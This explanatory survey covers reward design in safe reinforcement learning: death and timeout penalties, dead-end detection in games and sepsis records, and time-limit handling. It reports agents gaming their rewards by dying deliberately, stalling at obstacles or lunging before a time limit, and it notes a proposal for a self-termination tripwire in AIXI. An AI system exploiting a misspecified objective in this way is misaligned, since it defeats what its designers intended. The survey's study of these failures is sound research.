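Many of the values in the info dictionary have no effect on the reward. If Mario loses a power-up, misses every coin or crushes an enemy, r changes only if his position or the clock also changes. Getting stuck has no label of its own, but it lowers the return because v falls to 0 while the clock penalty continues.

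MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario* has five separate rewards: distance, time, −25 for death, +100 for collecting coins, and points for killing an enemy. The user chooses how to weigh them, and with equal weights one coin reward would offset four deaths. The environment rewards killing enemies, whereas HASARD treats killing a neutral character as a cost. There is still no penalty for losing a power-up.

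### The specifications compared

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) adapted CoinRun to study safety. They removed the crates and every obstacle except lava, reduced the controls to six actions, and added a negative reward for failure. They also built a simpler world, a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. The table lists their two tasks alongside the others.

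| Environment | Reward for progress | Death | Timeout | Events with no reward of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, original | Fixed amount for the coin | 0 | 0, after 1,000 steps | Death, getting stuck |
| CoinRun, Procgen | 10 for the coin | 0 | 0 | Death, getting stuck |
| CoinRun with lava only | +5 for the coin | −5 | −5, after 1,000 steps | Getting stuck, until time runs out |
| Lava gridworld | +1 for the goal | −1 | 0, after 50 steps | Getting stuck |
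| Super Mario Bros | Pixels moved to the right | −15 | Probably −15, as a death | Lost power-ups, coins, harm to enemies |
| MO-Supermario | Distance, coins and kills, kept separate | −25 | Probably −25, as a death | Lost power-ups |

Only the gridworld gives clearly different rewards for dying and running out of time. In lava-only CoinRun, both give −5. Yet when Kenton and colleagues evaluated their agents, they counted only a fall into lava as a catastrophe and described a timeout as an acceptable failure.

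A short calculation shows what is missing. Let s be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the coin. Without discounting, its average return is

5s − 5(1 − s) = 10s − 5

The formula doesn't include the share of levels that end in a fall. An agent that solves 80% of levels and runs out of time in the rest has an average return of 3. A second agent that solves 85% and falls into the lava in the other 15% has an average return of 3.5, so training favours it, although it is much worse by the researchers' standard. With the gridworld's rewards, the first agent would average 0.8 and the second 0.7, so training would favour the first.

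The penalty doesn't change which policies are best. In Procgen's CoinRun, where failure gives no reward or penalty, the average return is 10s, where s is the probability of reaching the coin. Subtracting 5 from every policy's return leaves their order the same. Without discounting, adding the same penalty to every kind of failure gives the agent no reason to be careful beyond the one it already had, which is to reach the coin, though a designer may believe that it does.

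Kenton and colleagues describe their setting as undiscounted but list a "decay rate" of 0.999 for the CoinRun agents. If this is the discount factor, a fall after 50 steps reduces the return, measured from the start of the episode, by about 4.8, and a timeout after 1,000 steps reduces it by about 1.8. The agent would then have some reason to prefer a timeout, but only because it happens later. Giving 0 for a timeout, as in the gridworld, would have expressed this preference more directly.

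### Avoiding lava on new maps

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an agent that has encountered a danger in training will avoid it in a new place. The agent could fall into lava as often as necessary in a simulator, then had one attempt at each unseen map, with no further learning. A self-driving car faces a similar test when it moves from the simulator to a street it has never driven on.

The gridworld agents learned with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the return of each action. The agent saw the whole map in the easier setting, but in the harder one it saw only the three-by-three area around it and uncovered the rest by moving. After training on 1,000 maps, the basic agent still walked into lava on new ones. Its training reward had correctly distinguished lava from timeouts, so a well-chosen penalty was not enough to make the agent recognise the danger everywhere.

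Two additions reduced the number of catastrophes significantly. One was an ensemble of nine networks that started from different random settings and learned independently. The agent averaged their estimates for each action and took the action with the highest average. This works when most of the networks have learned to avoid a lava square and a few have not. In one example, one of the nine networks gave its highest estimate to moving left, into lava, but a different action had the highest average.

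The other addition was a danger classifier, which the researchers called a blocker. During training, they stored every state-action pair and labelled it by whether it had led straight into lava. They then trained a separate network to predict the label. On a new map, the agent proposes its preferred action and has to try its next choice if the classifier's danger estimate exceeds a threshold. If the classifier rejects every action, the episode ends. The simulator supplied the labels, whereas a similar blocker that Saunders and colleagues had used in their Atari experiments relied on labels from a human overseer.

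With more than 100 training maps, the agent with a blocking classifier had fewer catastrophes than basic DQN but also solved fewer new maps. The researchers suspect that the classifier blocked too many harmless moves. They consider the trade-off a good one for real applications, where avoiding catastrophes matters much more than solving most of the tasks. The trade-off is visible because they reported both the share of maps solved and the share that ended in lava.

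### Why the same approach failed in CoinRun

For CoinRun, the researchers used PPO to train five agents on each of four sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They combined the five agents from each set either by majority vote or by averaging their logits, the raw scores that each network converts into action probabilities. Neither method caused many fewer catastrophes than a single agent, though there was a slight improvement with only 10 training levels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorised details, did worse than the ordinary agent.

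Kenton and colleagues think the reason is the delay between a mistake and its result. In the gridworld, a wrong step puts the agent in the lava immediately. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava a few steps after a bad jump and cannot save itself in the air. Each network therefore has to recognise a bad jump before the agent leaves the ground, by judging speed and distance in an image of an unfamiliar level. A vote among the five networks doesn't help if they all misjudge the same jump. A classifier that recognises danger only one step ahead would have the same problem, but the CoinRun experiments did not include one.

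The shared −5 might also have contributed, since training gave the agents little reason to prefer waiting at the edge to an uncertain jump. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with a different reward for timeouts, so this is untested. The networks were small and learned from scratch on at most 200 levels, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fall. However, the difference between what the reward measured and what the evaluation counted does not depend on the size of the network.

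### Predicting a fall

Since the ensemble did not prevent falls, Kenton and colleagues tested whether it could at least predict them, so that the agent could call a human for help. The researchers took the mean μ of the five PPO agents' value estimates for the current state and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the estimates disagree, and combined them:

U = αμ + βσ

The weights α and β set how much the average and the disagreement count towards U. The system calls for help when U passes a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more falls but raises more false alarms, which waste the human's time. The researchers therefore compared predictors over the whole range of thresholds, using one episode on each of 1,000 new levels.

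Disagreement was useful under narrow conditions. Including σ clearly improved predictions of a fall in the next step for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less with predictions over the next ten steps, which were generally worse than one-step predictions with or without σ. It also helped less for agents trained on 25 levels, possibly because agents with more training agree more often, including when they are wrong.

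Prediction worked best one step before the fall, but a warning that late is the least useful in this game. The character is usually already in the air above the lava, and a human who takes the controls can no longer save it. A warning ten steps ahead might come before the jump, while the human can still prevent the fall, but predictions were weaker that far ahead.

### Distance to danger in Super Mario Bros

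If a fall is hard to predict from experience, a designer can mark the area around a hazard as dangerous in advance. Three 2024 bachelor's theses from the University of Groningen tried versions of this in Super Mario Bros. The projects were small and their training was unstable, so they are weak evidence about which method works best. They are more useful as examples of what happens when an experimenter measures safety by counting deaths.

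In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Super Mario Bros using Heuristics*, Abdul Aziz divided the game into safe, dangerous and fatal states. With the standard reward, the agent learned to die at once by running into an enemy, because Mario stops losing points to the clock when he dies. If Mario is stuck with 300 units of time left, he loses 300 points by waiting, before discounting, and 15 by dying. Abdul Aziz added a further penalty for deaths caused by enemies and pits. In the main experiment, a program also searched the screen for Goombas, the game's most common enemy, and forced Mario to jump to the right whenever one came within a set distance. Abdul Aziz chose the distance by trying several values for 1,000 episodes each.

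With the forced jump, the agent almost stopped dying after about 10,000 of its 20,000 training episodes, and its episodes became much longer. At about the same point, its average reward dropped and stayed low. The agent had probably found a way to survive without getting far, because a skilled player who survived that long would have earned more reward by moving right.

Folkers, in *Backup policies for safe reinforcement learning in Mario*, changed the agent's reward near a threat instead of changing its action. A state counted as critical if Mario was within 20 pixels of a Goomba or a pit, in a picture reduced to 84 pixels across. Folkers found this distance by recording a sequence of button presses that dodged the threats, then starting it at greater and greater distances until it always succeeded. This is a sensible way to set the distance because it bases the label on what Mario can still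 do. However, the distance is safe only for the threats tested, and the detector ignored turtles, which can also kill Mario.

Inside the zone, Folkers compared two rewards. With R for the game's normal reward and D for the distance to the nearest threat in pixels, they were

0.01R + 0.99D

and

−20 + 0.01R + 0.99D

Both formulas give more reward for keeping further away. They differ only by a constant, which matters because the formulas apply only inside the zone. At the edge, where D is 20, the version without the constant gives about 20 points per step, so an agent can gain by staying near a Goomba without getting too near. The other version gives about 0 at the edge and −15 at a distance of 5 pixels, so the agent does better to avoid the whole zone. Folkers found the negative version more promising, although none of the agents learned to play well enough for a firm conclusion.

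The agent with the negative version died less often than the others. It jumped over the first Goomba and then ran against a pipe until time ran out. Folkers suggests that it was avoiding the negative rewards further along the level. Staying at the pipe was a good solution to the problem as Folkers had specified it, because the zones covered enemies and pits but not the place where Mario stopped making progress.

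*Incorporating a Distance Metric to Induce Safe Behavior in Super Mario Bros* (Milenov) gave the network the distance to the nearest Goomba as an extra input but did not use it in the reward. The basic agent died more than 500 times during training. An agent that averaged three value estimates died 70 times, and one that also received the distance died 13 times in 10,000 episodes. This last agent had the worst scores, which collapsed shortly before the 2,000th episode and never recovered.

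Milenov ended an episode whenever the score had not increased for 100 moves and did not count this as a death. An agent that got past the first Goomba and then got stuck would therefore record almost no deaths, which Milenov considers a possible explanation for the low count of 13. Reporting how many episodes ended this way, along with the share of levels completed, would have shown whether the agent avoided deaths through skill or by getting stuck.

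## Finding the states from which failure cannot be avoided

Folkers used a 20-pixel zone around enemies and pits to estimate the last moment at which Mario can still escape. In CoinRun, labeling only the lava as unsafe marks the failure too late, because a character that has misjudged a jump cannot avoid the lava once it is in the air.

Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that breaks if it hits the floor, so the floor is the failure set. A rule against moving onto the floor doesn't protect the robot, because it can't avoid landing there once it has driven over the edge. The researchers therefore define the viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one policy avoids the failure set forever. The states outside the kernel are the failure set and the dead ends, such as every point in the air between the shelf and the floor. An agent that leaves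 the kernel fails within a finite time, whatever it does. An agent inside it can still fail by choosing badly, since the definition requires only that a safe policy exists.

Researchers use several names for these states. Massiani and colleagues call everything outside the kernel "unviable". *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) calls dead ends "irrecoverable". *TW-CRL* (2025) describes a related idea, "trap states", which an agent can never leave and which usually carry no label or negative reward. A pit with walls too high to climb would be a trap state even if nothing in it harmed the character.

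### The dead ends of a small level

In a small level with known rules, a designer can work out the dead ends by hand. One example is a pit five squares wide, with lava at the bottom and solid ground on both sides. At each step, a character in the air falls one square and can also move one square left or right. On the ground it can stand still indefinitely.

| Height | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
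| 3 | | | | | | | |
| 2 | | | | dead end | | | |
| 1 | | | dead end | dead end | dead end | | |
| 0 | ground | lava | lava | lava | lava | lava | ground |

The method is backward induction. It starts with the labelled states, adds every state whose actions all lead into the set, and repeats until nothing changes:

1. The set begins with the five lava squares, B0 to F0.
2. From C1, the character can reach only B0, C0 and D0, which are all lava, so C1 joins the set. D1 and E1 join for the same reason. B1 does not, because the character can steer left onto the ground at A0, and F1 has the same escape on the right.
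3. From D2, the character can reach only C1, D1 and E1, which are now all in the set, so D2 joins. C2 does not, because the character can steer to B1 and then to the ground.
4. From D3, the character can steer to C2 or E2. No new square qualifies, and the procedure stops.

The level has four dead ends. A character at D3 survives if it steers to the same side at every step. If it drops straight down to D2, it can no longer avoid the lava, although it won't touch it for another two steps. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call such a decisive mistake a "fault", meaning an action that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. They look for faults in trained policies so that engineers know which decisions to repair.

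The result depends on the controls as well as the map. If the character couldn't steer in the air, every square above the lava would be a dead end, however high. The result also depends on speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time.

Schmalz and Jain describe a version that avoids rescanning the whole level on each pass by working backwards from each newly marked state to the actions that could lead there. Its running time is at worst proportional to the number of possible transitions, but it has to store the states it marks. On their test problems, which had up to 80 integer variables, the program ran out of memory while it was still listing the failure states. A more compact way of storing the states also failed after a few steps.

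They had more success with the narrower problem of checking whether a single state is safe. Their program starts with a candidate policy for that state, follows all its possible results, and changes the policy wherever it reaches an unsafe state. It solved almost every test case within a second, because it often found a loop in which the agent could stay safe forever, or quickly found that every option failed. Both programs need a complete model of what each action can do.

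### When chance is involved

Suppose that the character's steering fails one time in ten, at random, and it then drops straight down. The useful quantity is now the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from a state. If m(s) is that probability, then m is 1 in the lava, 0 on the ground, and elsewhere

m(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. From B1, the best action is to steer left, which fails with probability 0.1. From C2, steering left leads to B1 nine times in ten and to the dead end C1 otherwise, so m is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. From D3 it is 0.271, and from D2 it is still 1.

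"Unavoidable" now has two possible meanings. If it means that failure is certain whatever the agent does, the dead ends are the same four squares as before. If it means that no policy can guarantee safety, every square above the lava is a dead end, because the steering might fail at every step. This includes B10, ten squares up at the edge of the pit, even though the best policy from there ends in the lava only about once in ten billion attempts. Schmalz and Jain use this stricter standard of safety, which assumes that every chance event has its worst possible result.

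Massiani and colleagues prove their results only for systems without randomness. They expect the results to extend to random systems if the viability kernel is replaced by the "invariance kernel", the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever disturbance occurs. In the example, this kernel includes the ground. If a gust could blow the character into the pit from anywhere on the ground, the kernel would be empty. In such cases, the researchers recommend limiting the risk of failure instead. For a designer who has to tell B1 from B10, the probability of failure is more useful than either definition of a dead end.

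### Learning dead ends from experience

Often there is no model to work backwards through, only a record of what happened. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied dead ends because they slow down learning. An agent in a dead end will reach a bad terminal state whatever it does, and Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) note in a related patent application that it learns almost nothing from the steps it takes before then. The problem is worst when the reward is far away and dead ends lie all along the route, as on a narrow bridge. The 2019 paper calls this the "bridge effect".

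The solution is to learn a second value function that leaves out the task's rewards. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) gives a reward of −1 for entering an undesired terminal state and 0 for everything else, and sets γ to 1. Every path from a dead end then has a return of −1, so the dead end's value is −1. Conversely, if a state's best possible value is −1, every path from it must end badly, because any chance of another ending would raise the average.

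For other states, the value is minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending. It is −0.1 at B1 and −0.19 at C2, the same numbers as in the calculation above. But the agent can learn these values from experience, without knowing how often the steering fails.

Discounting would make this reading incorrect. With γ = 0.9, the value at D2 would be −0.9, because the character reaches the lava on the second step. A state with a 90% chance of immediate death would have the same value, and a dead end many steps from failure would look fairly safe.

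Fatemi and colleagues use the values to limit how often a policy may choose an action. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards, the policy must satisfy

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a. An action with an 80% chance of leading to a bad ending has a value of −0.8, so the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This is a sensible limit for exploring a video game, and the 2019 paper tested it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It is a loose one for a catastrophe, since it still allows a very dangerous action one time in five.

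### Dead ends in intensive care

The 2021 paper applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers cannot test treatments on patients to see which ones fail, so the team used past records from a Boston hospital, covering 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each record included 44 measurements, such as blood pressure and age, in four-hour steps. The actions were the 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

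One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. A second estimated the value described above, with death as the undesired ending. As a check on the second, a third estimated the corresponding value for recovery, with a reward of +1 for recovering. The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for a separate 20%.

A state received a red flag if its median value over the 25 treatments was at most −0.25 on the death network and at most 0.75 on the recovery network. The researchers used the median because the highest value might belong to a treatment that was rare in the data and whose value the network had overestimated. A yellow flag, meant as an earlier warning, had thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. The table gives the share of patients whose state had a red flag at each time before their record ended.

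| Hours before the end | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The flags were rare but informative. Four hours before the end, the researchers flagged roughly 60 of the 282 test patients who died and 8 of the 2,660 who survived, so they missed more than three-quarters of the deaths. They flagged individual treatments in the same way. A day before the end, 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died received a red flag, compared with 0.6% for survivors.

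Fatemi and colleagues also examined 151 patients whose records extended far enough before and after their first flag. Patients who later died and those who survived had similar values before the flag, but their values diverged afterwards. The values had begun to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the treatments given had clearly lower values than the best five of the 25. They take this as a sign that better treatments were available.

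The evidence that the flagged patients were in dead ends is weaker than the theory suggests. A dead end has a value of −1 in theory, but the red flag starts at −0.25, so it is closer to meaning "high risk" than "beyond saving". Flagged patients who survived were certainly not in dead ends, and those who died may not have been either, because nobody knows what another treatment would have done. The researchers also based the thresholds on histograms, and the published histograms show the test patients. If they chose the thresholds from those patients, the error rates would probably be higher on new ones.

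Medical decisions also complicate the data. The records count a patient as dying from the time of the last entry, which may be when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. In those cases, death may have been unavoidable partly because people had decided to stop trying to prevent it. Doctors also give stronger treatment to patients who look worse, sometimes for reasons that the 44 measurements don't capture, so a treatment can appear harmful because the patients who received it were sicker. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the system at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice. They warn that nobody should use a flag on its own to withhold treatment.

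In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue that the original method can be too optimistic because it relies on average outcomes. They estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and average only the worst part, such as the worst 10%. Their version gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

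Some of that gain may come from a stricter threshold. When every outcome is either −1 or 0, a patient with a 10% risk of death has an average outcome of −0.1, but the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is −1, the same as for certain death. With perfect estimates, the new measure would therefore rank patients no better than the old one. Real estimates are imperfect, though, and the team also trained the network to be less likely to overrate treatments missing from the data.

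### Avoiding dead ends and recovering in time

The flags in the hospital study were advice for doctors, but a robot can use the same kind of estimate to override its own actions. Recovery RL, an earlier method, has a task policy that optimizes reward and a recovery policy that takes over when the estimated risk of an action passes a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues object that Recovery RL estimates the risk of following the task policy, which performs badly early in training. They compare this to a beginner who drives off a few narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and never learns to drive on them. In the lava level, an untrained task policy might always drop straight down. A character following it from B5 would certainly land in the lava, so Recovery RL would treat B5 as very dangerous, even though a character there has five chances to steer to the ground.

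Their own method estimates the risk assuming that the recovery policy takes over after the next action. If the recovery policy is the safest possible, this risk is never higher than under the task policy, so the agent can explore at least as many actions at the same threshold. They train the recovery policy and the risk estimate beforehand, on recorded data that includes safe runs and failures.

The researchers also prove where to set the threshold if nothing is random and every dead end leads to failure within H steps. They discount future failures by γ and block any action with an estimated risk of γᴴ or more. In the original lava level, where steering always works, H is 2, so with γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.81. Steering left from D3 has a risk of 0 and is allowed. Dropping to D2 has a risk of exactly 0.81, so the recovery policy takes over. If steering can fail, even the best action from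 D3 carries some risk, and the proof no longer applies. In simulated control tasks, the method earned more reward with fewer safety violations than the alternatives the researchers tested.

Honari and colleagues leave the agent in control and change its reward instead. They multiply each positive reward by 1 − λQ, where Q is the estimated risk of failure and λ sets how much that risk reduces the reward. With λ = 1 and a risk of 0.3, a reward of 10 becomes 7. This gives the agent an incentive to turn back before it reaches the labelled state. In seven simulated robot tasks, the method considerably reduced safety violations compared with six other methods, with similar or higher rewards.

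### Marking dead ends by hand or leaving them to the agent

A designer can mark dead ends by hand, using a rule that other people can check, without a model or a record of failures. This works well when the boundary is simple, like the edge of a shelf, but an obvious rule fails even in the small lava level. Marking every square directly above the lava would include B1 and F1, from which the character can still land safely, and miss D2, from which it can't.

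In principle, the designer can label only the lava and use the learned value function to identify the states from which the agent cannot avoid it, since learning carries the penalty back to earlier states. Massiani and colleagues show that this works exactly in a simple case. If every reward is 0 apart from a penalty for failure, the value is negative outside the viability kernel and 0 inside it, however small the penalty. They recovered the kernel in this way for a model of a satellite that could crash or drift out of radio range. If the task has other rewards, the penalty must outweigh them, and it must be larger when more time passes between the mistake and the failure. The researchers therefore advise penalising the earlier of two linked states, such as going over the edge of the shelf rather than hitting the floor.

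Agents that learn from samples may not find the dead ends. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes a planning problem called Spanner, in which trained policies failed on instances with more spanners or nuts than those used in training. The policies had enough information to detect the dead ends. When the researchers calculated the values exactly instead of estimating them from samples, the policy solved every instance, which suggests that the original agents had not visited dead ends often enough. The exact calculation was feasible only for small instances.

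Neural networks add another difficulty. C2 and D2 are neighbours, but one is safe and the other is a dead end, and training a network on one of them also changes its estimate for the other. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their analysis does not hold when a neural network represents the values.

Learning a separate detector, as Fatemi and Zhang and their colleagues do, keeps the task's rewards out of the estimate and lets the designer add extra examples of failure. In the hospital study, two of the 64 examples in every training batch came from a set containing only the last steps of patients who died. However, someone has to have recorded those failures, which is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable with a real robot. A trained detector can be used for several tasks in the same environment, as long as the controls stay the same. If the character in the lava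 level lost its ability to steer, a detector trained beforehand would still rate B5 as safe.

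## Ending the episode and what it teaches the agent

A character that has fallen too far into the pit will reach the lava whatever it does. What the agent learns from this failure depends on what the program does next. Most programs end the episode, which replaces all future reward with zero even if the designer has set no penalty. This leaves the agent worse off if it was earning positive reward, but better off if it was receiving negative reward.

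### When dying early pays

In the small platform level, each step gives −0.1 and the coin gives +10. An agent that knows the safe detour gets a return of 8, so it has no reason to enter the pit even if the penalty P is 0. Now suppose the agent cannot yet find the coin and the level has a time limit of 1,000 steps. Wandering until the limit gives a return of −100, while walking straight into the pit takes 5 steps and gives −0.5 − P. The pit gives the higher return if P is below 99.5.

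A penalty of 50 would still lead the beginner to die on purpose, even though the coin is worth only 10. Its episodes would then last five steps, leaving it little chance to discover the coin. The Super Mario Bros agent that ran straight into an enemy had the same incentive, because dying stopped it from losing points to the clock.

Discounting lowers the threshold. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.1 per step gives a discounted total no lower than −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10, however long the agent wanders, so a penalty of about 10 is enough. Raising γ to 1 without changing the penalty brings the problem back.

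Adding the same constant to every reward can reverse the agent's preference between policies. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't affect the choice of policy, because every policy gains the same amount. When the agent's actions determine how long the episode lasts, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter episodes. The table shows the returns in the platform level without discounting or a penalty.

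| Reward per step | Into the pit after 5 steps | Wandering for 1,000 steps | Coin after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.5 | −100 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| +0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 12 |

Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step makes falling into the pit much worse than wandering, as the designer wanted. But wandering is now also better than taking the coin right away, because the coin ends the episode too. The best policy is to wait beside the coin and take it on the last step.

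In some games, an agent can score well with little more than a reward for staying alive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) gives the example of Breakout, where +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score because a player who survives keeps breaking bricks. To test what curiosity alone could achieve, the researchers removed the end-of-episode signal from training. Their agents still collected reward in Atari games and Super Mario Bros.

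### Death in the theory of general agents

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same effect in AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can sum to less than 1. The researchers interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

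Suppose an agent already knows how its environment works, and death has a value of 0. If no reward is negative and at least one action has a value other than 0, that action is worth more than death, so the agent never chooses certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, every other action is worth less than death, so the agent chooses death whenever it can. Moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. A designer can prevent this by including an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

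These theorems don't cover the platform level, which has both positive and negative rewards. The agent's preference there depends on the total reward it expects, which changes as it learns to find the coin. Martin and colleagues also suggest using the effect as a tripwire that would lead an agent to terminate itself if it became intelligent enough to threaten people.

They also show that when AIXI has to learn about its environment during a single life, its estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the path it actually follows, whatever the real risk. This happens because an agent that is still making observations has only ever seen itself survive. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the program records each death and then starts another episode.

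### Time limits in the value update

A time limit also stops the episode, but it shouldn't have the same effect on learning unless the limit is part of the task. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target y. With r for the reward just received and v(s′) for the estimated value of the new state, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives the correct target for a task that could have continued:

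y = r, if the environment ended the episode

y = r + γv(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright. With γ = 0.99, a state from which it could walk forever has a value of 100. If the time limit ends the episode mid-stride, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a terminal state uses a target of 1, the same as for a stride that ends in a fall. The robot passes through similar states at other times in the episode, when the program uses the correct target, so the estimate settles between 1 and 100.

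The program still runs, so the error can be hard to notice. One sign is an agent that learns normally and then stops improving. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* reports this pattern in several simulated control tasks, including two walking ones. Early in training, a walking agent falls long before the limit, so it rarely encounters the faulty target, but it reaches the limit more often as it improves. Another sign is that storing more past experience makes learning worse. As the agent improves, time-outs happen in different states, and the old records become misleading. In a grid task, the amount stored had almost no effect once the target was corrected.

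The correction can make a large difference. With it, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, particularly in the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks, where agents reach the time limit more readily. It notes that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits, so agents in two studies of the same task may have learned from different targets.

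If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains, and it may take more risks towards the end. When *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gave the hopping robot this information, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, since the episode would end before the fall could reduce its reward.

In a driving example from the same work, the best action depends on how much time is left. A car stuck in a queue receives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80%, but has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. If we assume that the car otherwise stays where it is, then one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it gives an 80% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 50% for staying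 in the queue. With two steps left, the car should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved forward, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. A collision only takes away the car's remaining chance of reaching the exit, and that chance shrinks as time runs out. A designer who cares about collisions for their own sake would have to add a penalty.

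### Losing a life in Atari

Many Atari games give the player several lives, so a researcher has to decide whether losing one ends the episode. Mnih and colleagues (2015) treated each lost life as a terminal state when training DQN, but tested it on whole games. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared training with and without this rule. With the rule, the average score in Breakout rose much faster, and the agent did significantly better in Seaquest throughout training.

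Discounting helps explain why an agent may not learn to avoid losing a life when the game continues afterward. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), most Atari agents use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gives them a planning horizon of about 100 steps. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and each life lasts about 1,000 steps. Early in its first life, the discounted value of its future is about 100. If it dies and the game continues with a new life, the value is still about 100, so the agent has little reason to avoid dying until it is on its last life. If the program treats the lost life as terminal, the value drops to 0. This discourages dying because almost all Atari games give positive rewards. In Pong, where the agent receives −1 whenever its opponent scores, ending the episode early could be an advantage.

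*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* defends ending the episode when the agent loses a life by arguing that most people know, the first time they play, that losing a life is bad. It says that a game in which the best policy would be to lose one is difficult to imagine, but Saunders and colleagues describe deliberate deaths in Road Runner that gain points. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, reports that the rule improves performance in some of the simpler games. In others it hinders the agent, which cannot learn what really happens after it loses a life. *Dopamine* therefore leaves the rule off by default.

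*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game is over. Its main objection to ending them when a life is lost is that a general agent should learn with as little game-specific information as possible, and the life counter is extra information. That is a good reason for comparing learning algorithms, but it matters less to an engineer who wants an agent to avoid accidents and already knows which events are accidents.

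The code can treat a lost life as the end of an episode in two ways. It can restart the game, which keeps the agent from practising the later parts, or it can record a terminal state in the agent's memory while the game continues. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested the second method and concluded that researchers should not compare the resulting scores with those of agents trained without life information.

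### Constraints as Terminations

Robots have many limits that they can exceed briefly without disaster, such as limits on motor torque. A designer could give each limit its own penalty, but would have to balance dozens of penalties against the task reward. *Constraints as Terminations* (CaT; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the loss of future reward as the penalty.

For each limit i, let cᵢ⁺ be the amount by which the robot exceeds it, or 0 if it stays within it. The termination probability is

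δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(cᵢ⁺ / mᵢ, 1)

where mᵢ is a moving average of the largest recent violation of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that the designer allows for it. The learning target becomes

y = (1 − δ)(r + γv(s′))

If δ is 0, this is the ordinary update. If δ is 1, the agent loses the current reward and everything after it.

Suppose a motor with a limit of 3 newton-metres applies 3.6, the largest recent excess is 1.2, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its current and future reward. After ten such steps in a row, it keeps 26%. The discount factor already acts like a small chance of the episode ending at every step, and a violation increases that chance.

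When δ is above 0, the robot keeps moving in the simulator and the algorithm keeps learning from what happens, but later rewards count for less. Chane-Sane and colleagues stress that their terminations are not resets. Implementing this takes a few lines of code in a standard algorithm such as PPO.

They trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12 with more than 60 such terms. Collisions of the body or knees and excessive foot forces were "hard" limits, with p = 1. The rest were "soft", with p rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore early on and face stricter enforcement later. On flat ground in simulation, it earned a total reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for a penalty-based method.

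The robot earned no reward when the researchers made every limit hard, or when any violation, however small, ended all future reward. They suggest this is because an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives any feedback to learn from.

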